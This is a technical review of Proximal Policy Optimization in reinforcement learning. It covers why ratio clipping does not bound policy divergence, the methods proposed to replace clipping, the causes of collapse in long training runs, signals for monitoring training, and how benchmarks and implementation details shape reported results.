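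Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this. A ratio already past the limit moves further out after any sufficiently small step if the gradient of the whole objective points even partly in that ratio's outward direction. They found that this condition held for 25 to 45 per cent of one million samples, depending on the task.

Momentum can also keep moving the policy after clipping removes a sample's gradient. Common optimisers follow a running average of recent gradients rather than only the latest one. If each new average keeps 0.9 of the old one, a steady gradient that suddenly drops to zero still produces as much further movement as nine ordinary steps, unless gradients from other samples oppose it.

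With ε = 0.2, the upper limit of the clipping range is 1.2, but the largest probability ratios in Wang and colleagues' experiments exceeded 4 on nearly all tasks. On three of the tasks, over 30 per cent of the ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. Clipping still restrained the policy considerably. When the researchers widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios grew much larger and training failed on every task. The clipped objective also favours nearby policies. Schulman and colleagues found that, along the direction of the first update on a simulated hopping robot, the objective peaked at a KL divergence of only about 0.02 from the initial policy.

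### Why a bounded ratio does not bound KL divergence

Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between successive policies can be arbitrarily large even if every sampled ratio stays within the clipping range. The proof applies to policies that choose among three or more actions and to policies that draw continuous actions from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The following example has three actions, and the rollout sampled only the first.

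| Action | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Contribution to KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (sampled) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | −0.09 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 6.42 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.399999 | 40 | −0.04 |

The sampled action's probability ratio is exactly at the clipping limit, yet the divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 6.3 nats, more than 600 times TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. The divergence is this large because the new policy almost never chooses an action that the old policy chose almost half the time. Each further tenfold cut in that action's probability would add about 1.1 nats, so the divergence has no upper limit. With only two actions, each with an old probability of 0.50, raising the first to 0.60 would leave 0.40 for the second, and the divergence would be 0.02 nats.

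With continuous actions, the policy can narrow while its mean shifts. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 0. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the mean moves to 0.21, the probability density at 0 stays almost the same, so the ratio is about 1. The KL divergence, however, is nearly 50 nats.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Simple Policy Optimization* that the theorem describes an extreme case with a single data point, whereas PPO trains on large batches. If the rollout visited the example's state 100 times, the second action would appear about 49 times. If that action had a positive advantage, those samples would strongly counteract the fall in its probability.

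The objection is weaker for robots, whose joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly. The training data then usually contain only one sampled action per state, and only the network's tendency to treat similar states alike limits how much the probabilities of the other actions change. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that unsampled actions can drift outside the trust region. The theorem establishes only what clipping permits, so how often this drift happens has to be measured.

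### The case for total variation

Sun, Kurin and colleagues reply in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) that KL divergence is the wrong quantity to check, because TRPO's bound depends on total variation distance. That distance never exceeds 1, and it is 0.49 in the three-action example.

If no action's ratio of new to old probability exceeded 1 + ε, the total variation distance between successive policies would be at most ε. That distance equals the total probability gained by the actions that became more probable. Each of these actions would gain at most ε times its old probability, and their old probabilities add up to at most 1.

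This argument needs a limit on the ratio of every action in every state, whether or not the rollout sampled it. The third action in the example, with a ratio of 40, breaks that condition. Sun and colleagues also found that PPO does not keep even the measured ratios in a useful range. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they lowered the learning rate steadily to zero and used the clip range that performed best, ε = 0.1. The ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. With these values, their theorem gives an upper limit of 3.48 on a distance that cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative. The ratios spread further with more passes over each batch.

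Even if clipping worked perfectly, it would not restore the improvement guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, a total variation distance of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1,584 in TRPO's bound, compared with a maximum return of 100 in the earlier example.

A practical advantage of total variation distance is that a program can estimate its average from the rollout. Xie and colleagues do this by taking half the average of |ρ − 1| over the old policy's actions. In the three-action example, the average of |ρ − 1| is 0.98. The third action contributes 0.39 of the 0.98 but has a probability of only 0.01 under the old policy, so a small sample will often miss it.

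### How much the learning rate does

Small steps can keep successive policies close without any clipping. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) removed ratio clipping from PPO, along with the clipping that many implementations apply to the critic's error and the gradient. They tuned the learning rate for this version and trained it on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten passes over each batch. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small throughout training, much as it did with ordinary PPO.

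Clipping is more important when the learning rate is too high for the number of passes over each batch, which helps explain why removing it caused failure in Wang and colleagues' experiments but not in Garg and colleagues'. However, Garg and colleagues measured an average, which can hide a very large change in a few states.

A small average divergence did not ensure good training. With 20 or 30 passes, the unclipped version's average divergence was still small, but performance fell and training became unstable. Beyond 30 passes, successive policies often diverged.

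Garg and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to outliers. As the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, a few samples with very large ratios can dominate the gradient. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed mean, the variance of the ratio becomes infinite once the new standard deviation is about 1.41 times the old one. Clipping discards many of the samples with extreme ratios. To test this explanation, they replaced all three kinds of clipping with an outlier-resistant average, which splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each and takes a multidimensional median of the results. This clearly improved the unclipped version on seven of the eight tasks and brought it close to ordinary PPO. Some of clipping's benefit may come from removing extreme samples rather than from keeping policies close.

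A learning rate that works for one network may not work for another. Xie and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks with policy networks of three and seven layers, keeping all other settings the same, and recorded the largest batch average of |ρ − 1|. With three layers, it was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it exceeded 100 on all six, and the average return was lower on every task. They did not retune the learning rate for the deeper network, so the experiment does not establish that PPO cannot train it. But anyone who enlarges a policy network and keeps the old settings cannot count on clipping to keep successive policies close.

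### Failures that standard benchmarks hide

Hsu and colleagues built small artificial problems to isolate the weaknesses of standard PPO. In one, each action is a single number. The reward peaks near −0.9 and is pure noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. A Gaussian policy first moved to the peak and narrowed around it, but after about ten iterations it drifted away and the reward collapsed.

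The narrowing makes the policy fragile. The gradient with respect to the mean is proportional to (a − μ)/σ², where a is the action, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. For an action two standard deviations from the mean, this is 2/σ, so it grows twentyfold as σ falls from 1 to 0.05. One unusual sample can then move the policy out of the rewarding interval. The next rollout contains almost nothing but noise, and such a narrow policy is unlikely to find the peak again.

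The second problem has 100 separate actions. Half earn nothing, one earns 1 on average and the rest earn about 0.5. PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs. If a batch doesn't include the best action, the update makes the mediocre ones more likely, so the best one is even less likely to appear in the next batch. Reducing the learning rate a hundredfold still left 15 per cent of runs stuck, while a version with a KL penalty found the best action in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the penalised version found the best action in about 30 per cent of runs and the clipped version in less than 10 per cent.

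Clipping can be too strict for actions that have a low probability under the old policy. It limits changes in proportion to the old probability, so at ε = 0.2 an action with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the limit, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. If every ratio stayed within the range, the rarer action would need at least 22 updates to reach 0.5, even if every batch included it. Wang and colleagues argue that this bias can trap a policy that initially gives the best action a low probability.

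In the third problem, the policy settled on a lower reward peak near its starting point and missed a higher one further away. Hsu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the initial Gaussian distribution. They avoided both this failure and the drift in the first problem by using a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed interval and can start out almost uniform.

All three problems are deliberately simple, so their failure rates do not carry over to robots. The failures do explain why success on common benchmarks may not carry over either, since the simulated robot tasks that Hsu and colleagues examined have preset action limits and mostly smooth rewards, and the Atari games have at most 18 actions.

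### What the replacements enforce

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to clipping. They differ mainly in what happens after the policy has moved too far.

| Method | Response when the policy has moved too far | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | The sample's own gradient becomes zero | Ratios and KL divergence can keep growing | Very little |
| TRPO's constraint | The algorithm shortens or rejects the step | A few states can change greatly | A constrained problem at every update |
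| KL penalty | A force pulls the policy back | The divergence depends on the penalty's strength | Tuning that strength |
| Early stopping | Training on the batch ends | The last pass may already have gone too far | Unused passes over the data |
| Rollback | The gradient reverses | Other samples can outweigh the reversal | One or two extra settings |
| Quadratic penalty | A force pulls the sampled ratio back | Unsampled actions can drift | A weaker push within the range |

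TRPO comes closest to enforcing a limit, but only on the average divergence. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of a simulated underwater vehicle, describes each policy update. The program runs ten iterations of an approximate solver to find a direction, scales the step to an average KL divergence of 0.01, and then tries shorter steps until one passes its checks.

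A KL penalty needs only ordinary gradient steps, but a single coefficient has to suit every sample. Colletti and Holzinger compared clipping with a fixed penalty and one that adjusts automatically, using five runs per task. The results were similar on the easier tasks. On Ant, clipping reached an average return of 2,193, against 16 for the fixed penalty and 159 for the adjusting one. On a simulated humanoid, the average returns were 660, 342 and 553, respectively. Colletti and Holzinger suggest that a penalty strong enough to restrain the few extreme samples holds back all the others. The better choice depends partly on the type of policy, since Hsu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did as well as clipping or better on most simulated robot tasks when the policy used a Beta distribution.

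Early stopping is the addition with the least overhead. Sun and colleagues dropped clipping and stopped training on a batch once the average of |ρ − 1| exceeded 0.25. This clearly outperformed PPO on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with five runs on each. Adding a stop based on measured KL divergence to ordinary clipped PPO also improved it considerably on four tasks. However, the program checks the threshold only after it has changed the policy, and it keeps the last change even if that change exceeded the threshold. The threshold also does not guarantee improvement. With γ = 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, an average deviation of 0.25 gives a penalty of 2,475 in Sun and colleagues' improvement bound.

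Rollback gives the objective a downward slope beyond the limit, where clipping makes it flat. For an action with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, clipping holds the term at 2.4, whereas Wang and colleagues' rollback, at their usual strength, lowers it to 2.22, so the objective improves if the ratio falls. Their full method, Truly PPO, applies a penalty when the KL divergence in a state passes a threshold and the policy change has improved that sample's term. It scored higher than PPO on five of six simulated robot tasks, including by 25 per cent on a walking task. They also proved that an idealised version never lowers the return, but the proof requires the same penalty coefficient as TRPO's bound, which was 39,600 in the earlier example, whereas they used 5 in the experiments.

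Xie and colleagues' Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty. Each sample contributes

ρÂ − |Â|(ρ − 1)² ÷ (2ε)

which is highest when the ratio is exactly 1 + ε for a positive advantage, or 1 − ε for a negative one. Beyond that point, the sample pulls its own ratio back. The price is a weaker push inside the range. At ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage has lost half of its push by the time its ratio reaches 1.1. In the experiments with three and seven layers, the batch average of |ρ − 1| never exceeded 0.2 under SPO. PPO earned more on three of the six tasks with the smaller network, and SPO earned more on all six with the larger one. Tighter control therefore helped most where clipping had lost control of the ratios.

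Several methods from 2026 build on SPO. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) uses PPO's clipping for actions with positive advantages and SPO's quadratic penalty for those with negative advantages. The trained policies then controlled two humanoid robots. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab added the penalty to their model predictive control method. The guarantee for each planning update still holds, because the penalised objective is never higher than the original. For language models, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) applies the same kind of smooth penalty to a divergence between policies instead of to the ratio.

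*Entropy Ratio Clipping* adds a limit based on entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. The limit accounts for unsampled actions, but it does not by itself bound the divergence between successive policies, because two actions can swap probabilities without changing the entropy.

Stronger limits on policy changes do not always prevent performance from collapsing. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) tested PPO on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, using three fixed KL coefficients and one that decreased during training, and performance collapsed with all four.

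## How long training runs collapse

PPO can also fail after a long period of success, even when the task has not changed. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) reports 30 runs in which PPO trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, for 50 million steps. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode and could not relearn to walk efficiently. A run of one million steps, a common benchmark length, would have ended while performance was still rising.

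The data changed during training even though the floor, the robot and the reward stayed the same. An improving policy visits new states and earns higher returns, so the policy and critic networks have to keep fitting new inputs, and the critic also has to fit new targets. Small updates slow this change but do not stop it. Researchers have found several ways the networks fail to adapt, and more than one can occur in the same run.

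### A critic that falls behind

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that PPO outperforms simpler policy gradient methods mainly because it trains its critic more, not because it keeps successive policies close. Each pass over a batch trains the critic as well as the policy. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, PPO with ten passes over each batch repeatedly pushed probability ratios past the clipping limits, but it still outperformed PPO with a single pass, which stayed within them.

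Another test replaced the minibatches with whole-batch gradient steps. With the 2017 settings for simulated robots, this would cut the critic's training from 320 steps per rollout to 10. PPO then failed to find a good policy on Hopper, and the critic's errors were large. The change also reduced the number of policy steps, so the test does not isolate the critic's effect. A cleaner test increased only the number of critic steps in the basic policy gradient method, which has no clipping. The method then matched or exceeded PPO on all the standard simulated control tasks. If this explanation is right, clipping helps partly by slowing changes to the policy while the critic's estimates catch up.

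Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 in a state where the improved policy now averages 15. At λ = 1, a below-average action that earns 13 gets an advantage of +3, so the update makes it more probable. Such errors cancel when averaged over all the actions the policy might take, because better actions get larger advantages. But *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), a study of language models, points out that they may not cancel in a finite batch. When PPO makes several passes over the batch, a wrong sign also changes which samples it clips. At λ below 1, errors in the critic's predictions for later states can also bias the update on average, as in the feedback that Su and colleagues analysed.

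A critic can fit its training targets closely and still be inaccurate, because those targets are partly built from its own earlier predictions. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that critics on a simulated walking task fitted their targets well, even on new data, but their predictions differed from the true values by about 50 per cent. These critics were still useful, since policies trained without one earned just over a tenth as much reward.

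### Updates too large for the data

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how accurate the policy's gradient estimates were. On a simulated humanoid, they computed a nearly exact gradient from 10 million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, a typical rollout. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The typical estimates agreed poorly with the nearly exact gradient, and a few had zero or negative similarity. Agreement worsened as training progressed and was lower on harder tasks. Late in training, steps that improved the surrogate objective often reduced the true return, and for PPO this was still true with much larger samples.

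The policies still kept improving during these runs, so poor gradient estimates do not by themselves cause collapse. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found that the better-performing configurations on Reacher, a simulated arm, had less accurate gradient estimates.

In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) treat each whole PPO iteration as one step of a noisy search to explain when the noise matters. In this model, if the steps are too large for the amount of data behind them, the policy approaches a good solution and then bounces around it.

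The experiments used a walking task with 512 different simulated robot bodies and five runs per setting. The PPO variant tested clips relative to a comparison policy, which is a moving average of recent policies. An older average restrains the policy more. With weak restraint, the success rate levelled off early even though the policy was still changing substantially. Reloading the stalled policies and raising the comparison policy's average age from 16 gradient steps to 256 restarted learning immediately, and the success rate reached that of runs that had used the stronger restraint from the start. Weakening the restraint in a successful run lowered its success rate to the earlier plateau. The stalled networks could therefore still learn, and the step size was limiting their progress. Tuning the learning rate did not remove the plateau.

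Collecting more data per update also helps, since four times as many independent samples halve the random error. On Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks, the standard setup with about 2,000 parallel environments stopped improving in under 10 billion steps and later got worse. With over a million environments on 128 GPUs, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. Each setting was run three times. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and taking more gradient steps on the larger rollout. On five simulated robot manipulation tasks, reducing the minibatch from 98,304 samples to 16,384 alone improved PPO substantially.

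All of this evidence comes from tasks with frequent rewards. Nobody can train on a million copies of a physical robot, but a program can approximate having more copies by collecting experience for longer before each update.

### Loss of distinct features

In other runs, the network itself deteriorates. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) measured the *feature rank* of the policy network. The features are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and their rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99 per cent of their variation over a batch. When the rank is very low, the network represents many different states in nearly the same way.

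One study trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing each robot with two types of network unit and using five runs per setting. Feature rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot setups. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. More passes over each batch made performance collapse sooner, but with long enough training it collapsed at every number of passes tested.

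By the end of a collapse, nearly all units in the last layer had stopped responding to the input. The policy then gave every action nearly the same probability, and these probabilities were almost identical in every state. The network had also become worse at learning arbitrary new targets, which made recovery unlikely.

Clipping did not prevent this. An update for one sample changes the shared weights, which can push another sample's ratio past the limit, and merged features strengthen the effect. Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network in which only one unit of the last layer still works. Suppose the unit outputs 2 in state x and 1 in state y, and the policy starts by giving each of two actions a probability of 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states. With ε = 0.2, its probability reaches the limit of 0.6 first in x, when it is only 0.55 in y. Updates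 for y then continue to raise it in both states, and by the time it reaches 0.6 in y, it is 0.69 in x, a ratio of 1.38. In a network with many distinct features, updates for x and y would interfere less.

The Atari runs fit this account. Ratios below the clipping range were much more extreme when feature rank was very low, but they showed no clear relationship with rank while it was still high. Poor features therefore explain why clipping breaks down near a collapse, but they do not explain every ratio outside the range.

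The most consistent remedy was a penalty on changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer between the data-collecting policy and the new one. It eliminated collapse on two Atari games, Phoenix and NameThisGame, in 15 runs per game. Letting the policy and critic share their hidden layers helped on these games, where rewards are frequent, but was harmful on Gravitar, where they are rare. Sharing also became harmful on Phoenix when the researchers hid 90 per cent of the rewards. Changes to the optimiser sometimes helped but did not reliably prevent collapse. The networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers, so collapse may be more or less frequent in other designs.

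### Loss of plasticity

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn something new after earlier training. Dohare and colleagues tested it by changing the friction between Ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so the robot had to adapt its gait each time. Over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then got progressively worse.

Adam, the optimiser that most PPO implementations use, caused part of the problem. It divides a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their size, which by default covers a much longer period. If gradients suddenly grow, the steps also grow until the measure of size adjusts. Averaging both over the same period delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

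Two additions worked much better, and with either one PPO largely kept its ability to adapt. *L2 regularisation* pulls the weights towards zero. *Continual backpropagation* replaces a few of the least-used units with fresh random ones, and Dohare and colleagues combined it with a little L2 regularisation. In the runs with constant friction, performance with continual backpropagation kept improving for all 50 million steps. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a small remaining decline on the changing floor.

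In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) looked for the same problem in a maze game and in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They trained PPO for ten rounds with 100 levels at a time and repeated each experiment five times. Between rounds they scrambled the image, replaced the levels or added new ones. For comparison, they also ran a version in which they reset all the network's weights before every round.

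When the image or the levels changed, the network that kept its weights learned less well in later rounds than the reset network. This happened even when the new levels came from the same source as the old ones. When the researchers added new levels while keeping the old ones, earlier training improved performance on the training levels but reduced it on unseen levels.

Several remedies developed for other kinds of learning, including resetting only the final layer, did not fully solve the problem. Methods that continually pulled the weights back towards their initial state worked best. One shrinks every weight by a millionth after each gradient step and adds a millionth of a fresh random weight. This method gave the best results overall when combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The combination also improved scores across 20 runs on Montezuma's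 Revenge, an Atari game in which the player keeps discovering new rooms.

Resetting the whole network restores plasticity but erases the policy. Some other algorithms can then relearn quickly from stored experience, which PPO does not keep. *AltNet* (2025) alternates between two networks that learn in parallel, so that one can maintain performance after the other is reset. Over 10 million steps on Ant, ordinary PPO improved and then declined, PPO with plain resets collapsed after the resets, and the alternating version kept its gains.

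### Loss of randomness

The collapse in the changing-friction experiment may have a simpler cause, which is that the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian policy tends to shrink during training. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 runs per method and recorded σ. In ordinary PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, while the methods that prevented collapse also kept σ higher.

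Grieco and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a shrinking σ increases both the policy's gradient and the curvature of PPO's objective, with the curvature growing at least as fast as 1/σ². Halving σ then makes the curvature about four times as large, so the largest stable learning rate falls to about a quarter. A learning rate that was safe early in training can therefore become too high later. Measurements over 30 runs on a simulated robot arm closely matched the predicted growth.

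To test whether σ was a cause, they gave ordinary PPO the same σ at each stage of training as the runs with L2 regularisation and the adjusted Adam. This alone produced comparable rewards. L2 regularisation may therefore help on this task mainly by keeping the policy random. Many programs store the logarithm of σ, and in those programs L2 regularisation pulls the logarithm towards zero and so pulls σ towards 1.

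The new experiment also corrected the ranking of remedies by scoring policies with their random noise switched off. Dohare and colleagues had left the noise on, which makes methods with different σ hard to compare. In the new ranking, L2 regularisation and the matched σ did equally well, and continual backpropagation scored 20 per cent lower.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ fully explains why the remedies work. This conclusion is convincing for this benchmark but too broad for PPO in general. The collapsed Atari policies in Moalla and colleagues' study were highly random, and their actions were button presses, which have no σ to shrink. Preventing collapse was also not enough to restore adaptation. When Grieco and colleagues let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², the reward no longer collapsed but stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000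 for the better methods.

They also trained a simulated seven-joint arm to reach target positions, then locked its base joint and continued training. With σ reset to its initial value of 1, the policy learned the altered task within about 100 iterations. A bonus for randomness worked less well at every strength tested. The researchers then ran the median policy for each method on a real arm with 50 targets. The reset policy scored 0.045 on a combined measure of position and orientation, against −0.009 for the best alternative. The difference was statistically significant across targets, but they tested only one policy per method, so the result does not account for variation between training runs.

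### Frozen policies, continued learning and warning signs

Freezing a policy stops all of these failures from getting worse. For a frozen robot controller, a collapse wastes training time but does not endanger the machine, provided the developers saved earlier versions and tested the one they chose. Freezing does not repair existing damage, so if the features have already begun to merge, the policy will keep treating different states alike. Even a policy that performs well may have lost plasticity or randomness, which matters if its owners later want to retrain it for a new payload or a broken joint.

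A system that keeps learning while in use can still fail in any of these ways, and changes in its users or surroundings can make it fail sooner. The measurements below can help detect problems before the return collapses, but each misses some of them.

| Signal | Warning pattern | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between successive policies | Large changes while the return stays flat | A big change in a few states |
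| Critic error against actual returns | Errors vary as much as the returns do | A constant error in every state |
| Feature rank | A steady fall, to single digits on Atari | Problems that leave the features intact |
| Randomness of the policy | σ near zero, or the same random behaviour in every state | A critic that has fallen behind |
| Weight size and inactive units | Steady growth in either | Updates too large for the data |

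KL divergence is most informative when considered with the amount of data. Beukman and colleagues divide the number of samples in a rollout by the KL divergence of the update, so 2,048 samples and a divergence of 0.02 give about 100,000. Runs with a low ratio stalled early, and those with a high ratio learned slowly. The best ratio rose with the length of the run, so settings tuned on a short run may be unsuitable for a system that learns for months. A large divergence also makes the gradient estimated from old data less accurate. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) reports a test in which the whole reward depended on the last step, and the cosine similarity between PPO's gradient and the true one fell to 0.20 at a divergence of about 0.33. When the reward built up over several steps, the similarity fell only to 0.95.

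For the critic, a common measure is *explained variance*:

1 − (variance of the prediction errors) ÷ (variance of the returns)

Explained variance, a measure of how well the critic predicts returns, is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the returns. If the returns have a variance of 100 and the errors a variance of 120, the result is −0.2. A value of 1 means that the errors are constant, and ideally zero. *EVPO* (2026), a study of language-model training, shows that a critic whose explained variance is zero or less adds at least as much noise to the advantages as it removes. A single batch is enough to compute explained variance.

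Entropy alone is not enough to identify a collapsed policy. The collapsed policies that Moalla and colleagues observed had high entropy and behaved the same in every state, but a useful policy can also be uncertain in many states while still favouring different actions in each. Comparing action probabilities across states distinguishes the two. Feature rank also needs to be tracked over time, because some compression can be useful and no single threshold suits every task.

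The speed of a decline may help identify its cause. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity loss usually caused gradual declines, while unstable value estimates caused catastrophic ones, and that sensor noise made the instability more likely. The study's agents learned a value for each action, which PPO's critic does not do. PPO's collapse on Ant was also severe. A sudden drop is a reason to check the critic first, but does not rule out plasticity loss.

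Reloading a saved policy, as Beukman and colleagues did, is a more direct test. If learning resumes with smaller policy changes or more data per update, the network can still learn and the earlier updates were too large. If learning does not resume, restoring σ is a simple next step for a Gaussian policy because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

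## What a benchmark score for PPO measures

A published score depends partly on how long researchers run the algorithm, which determines whether a collapse like PPO's on Ant shows up. It also depends on the tasks, the code, the number of runs and the averaging method they choose, and a different choice can change which algorithm ranks first.

### The original results

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. They compared clipping with KL penalties on seven robot tasks, scoring each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes. The table gives the result for every setting in that comparison, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

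| Restraint on the policy | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adjusting KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | coefficient = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty version, but raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the clipped score by 0.12, putting it below four of the seven penalty settings. Schulman and colleagues then compared PPO with tuned versions of TRPO and other earlier algorithms on the same tasks. They used ε = 0.2, the value that had just scored highest on those tasks, and PPO came first on almost all of them.

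"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares PPO on Atari with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER, which reuses stored experience. It reports how many of 49 games each algorithm won under two scoring rules, with three runs per game.

| Scoring rule | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

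The first rule favours fast learning. Suppose one algorithm climbs steadily to a score of 80 in the first tenth of training and stays there, while another climbs steadily to 100 over the whole run. The first algorithm averages 76 and the second only 50, although the second ends with the better policy. PPO generally learned faster but ACER more often finished higher, so PPO lost first place on at least 11 games when the rule changed.

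For a robot with frozen weights, only the final policy matters. The average over training is more relevant to a product that learns from its users, because those users also experience the bad early policies. Neither count is strong evidence of a general ranking. If PPO and ACER were equally likely to win each game, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 19 would occur about a quarter of the time.

Even a "final" score usually averages over many policies. Episodes of HalfCheetah last 1,000 steps, so with rollouts of 2,048 steps the last 100 episodes span about 49 updates. A developer would deploy only one of those policies, which may perform better or worse than the average.

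### What the code contributes

The 2017 results may not be due to clipping alone. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards and observations, starts the networks from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. None of the nine additions depends on clipping, so Engstrom and colleagues could add them to TRPO or remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average below.

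| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions improved PPO by 17 to 20 per cent and TRPO by 9 to 76 per cent. On Walker2d, PPO without the additions scored no higher than plain TRPO, so they account for PPO's whole lead over TRPO on that task. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions clearly beat PPO.

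PPO without clipping scored close to the full algorithm on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the clipped version scored 15 per cent higher, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it summarises the last row by calling the two indistinguishable. The unclipped version also had a policy learning rate five to eight times lower, chosen by a search that covered the additions as well. This agrees with Garg and colleagues' finding that small enough steps can achieve much of what clipping does.

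The additions even changed how far the policy moved. Under the same clipping rule on Humanoid, the average KL divergence between successive policies drifted upwards during training without the additions, but peaked about halfway through and then fell with them.

A larger study suggests that clipping contributes more to PPO's performance. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When they tuned each objective's own settings, PPO's still did best on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks. The other settings started close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO, although the 2017 paper had not tuned those defaults on Ant or Humanoid.

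The two studies are compatible because Andrychowicz and colleagues did not include TRPO among the objectives they compared. The weak results of the plain policy gradient confirmed that limiting policy changes helps when the program reuses data, but Engstrom and colleagues' results give little reason to think that clipping is a better limit than TRPO's.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found large effects from details that papers rarely mention. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights improved the Humanoid score by 66 per cent on its own. Rescaling the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Clipping changes in the critic's predictions, as OpenAI's code did, made results worse at every threshold they tried.

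Such findings do not always carry over to other tasks. The survey for economists calls the distinction between a finished episode and one cut off by a time limit the most consequential detail. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this distinction had no effect on their five robots, probably because the limit of 1,000 steps was so long. It could matter a great deal on a task with a limit of 50 steps.

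### Five programs called PPO

Most teams download PPO rather than write it themselves. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which implementation they use. They gave five popular codebases the same settings, close to the original PPO ones, and trained each on 56 Atari games with five runs per game. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes, scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1.

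OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL each beat the human score in half of their 280 runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15 per cent. Tianshou's developers traced their result to a misleading code example in their repository. Nobody has explained RLlib's result, and Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured it wrongly. The gap therefore reflects both how well each codebase works and how easy it is to set up, and both affect a company that adopts one.

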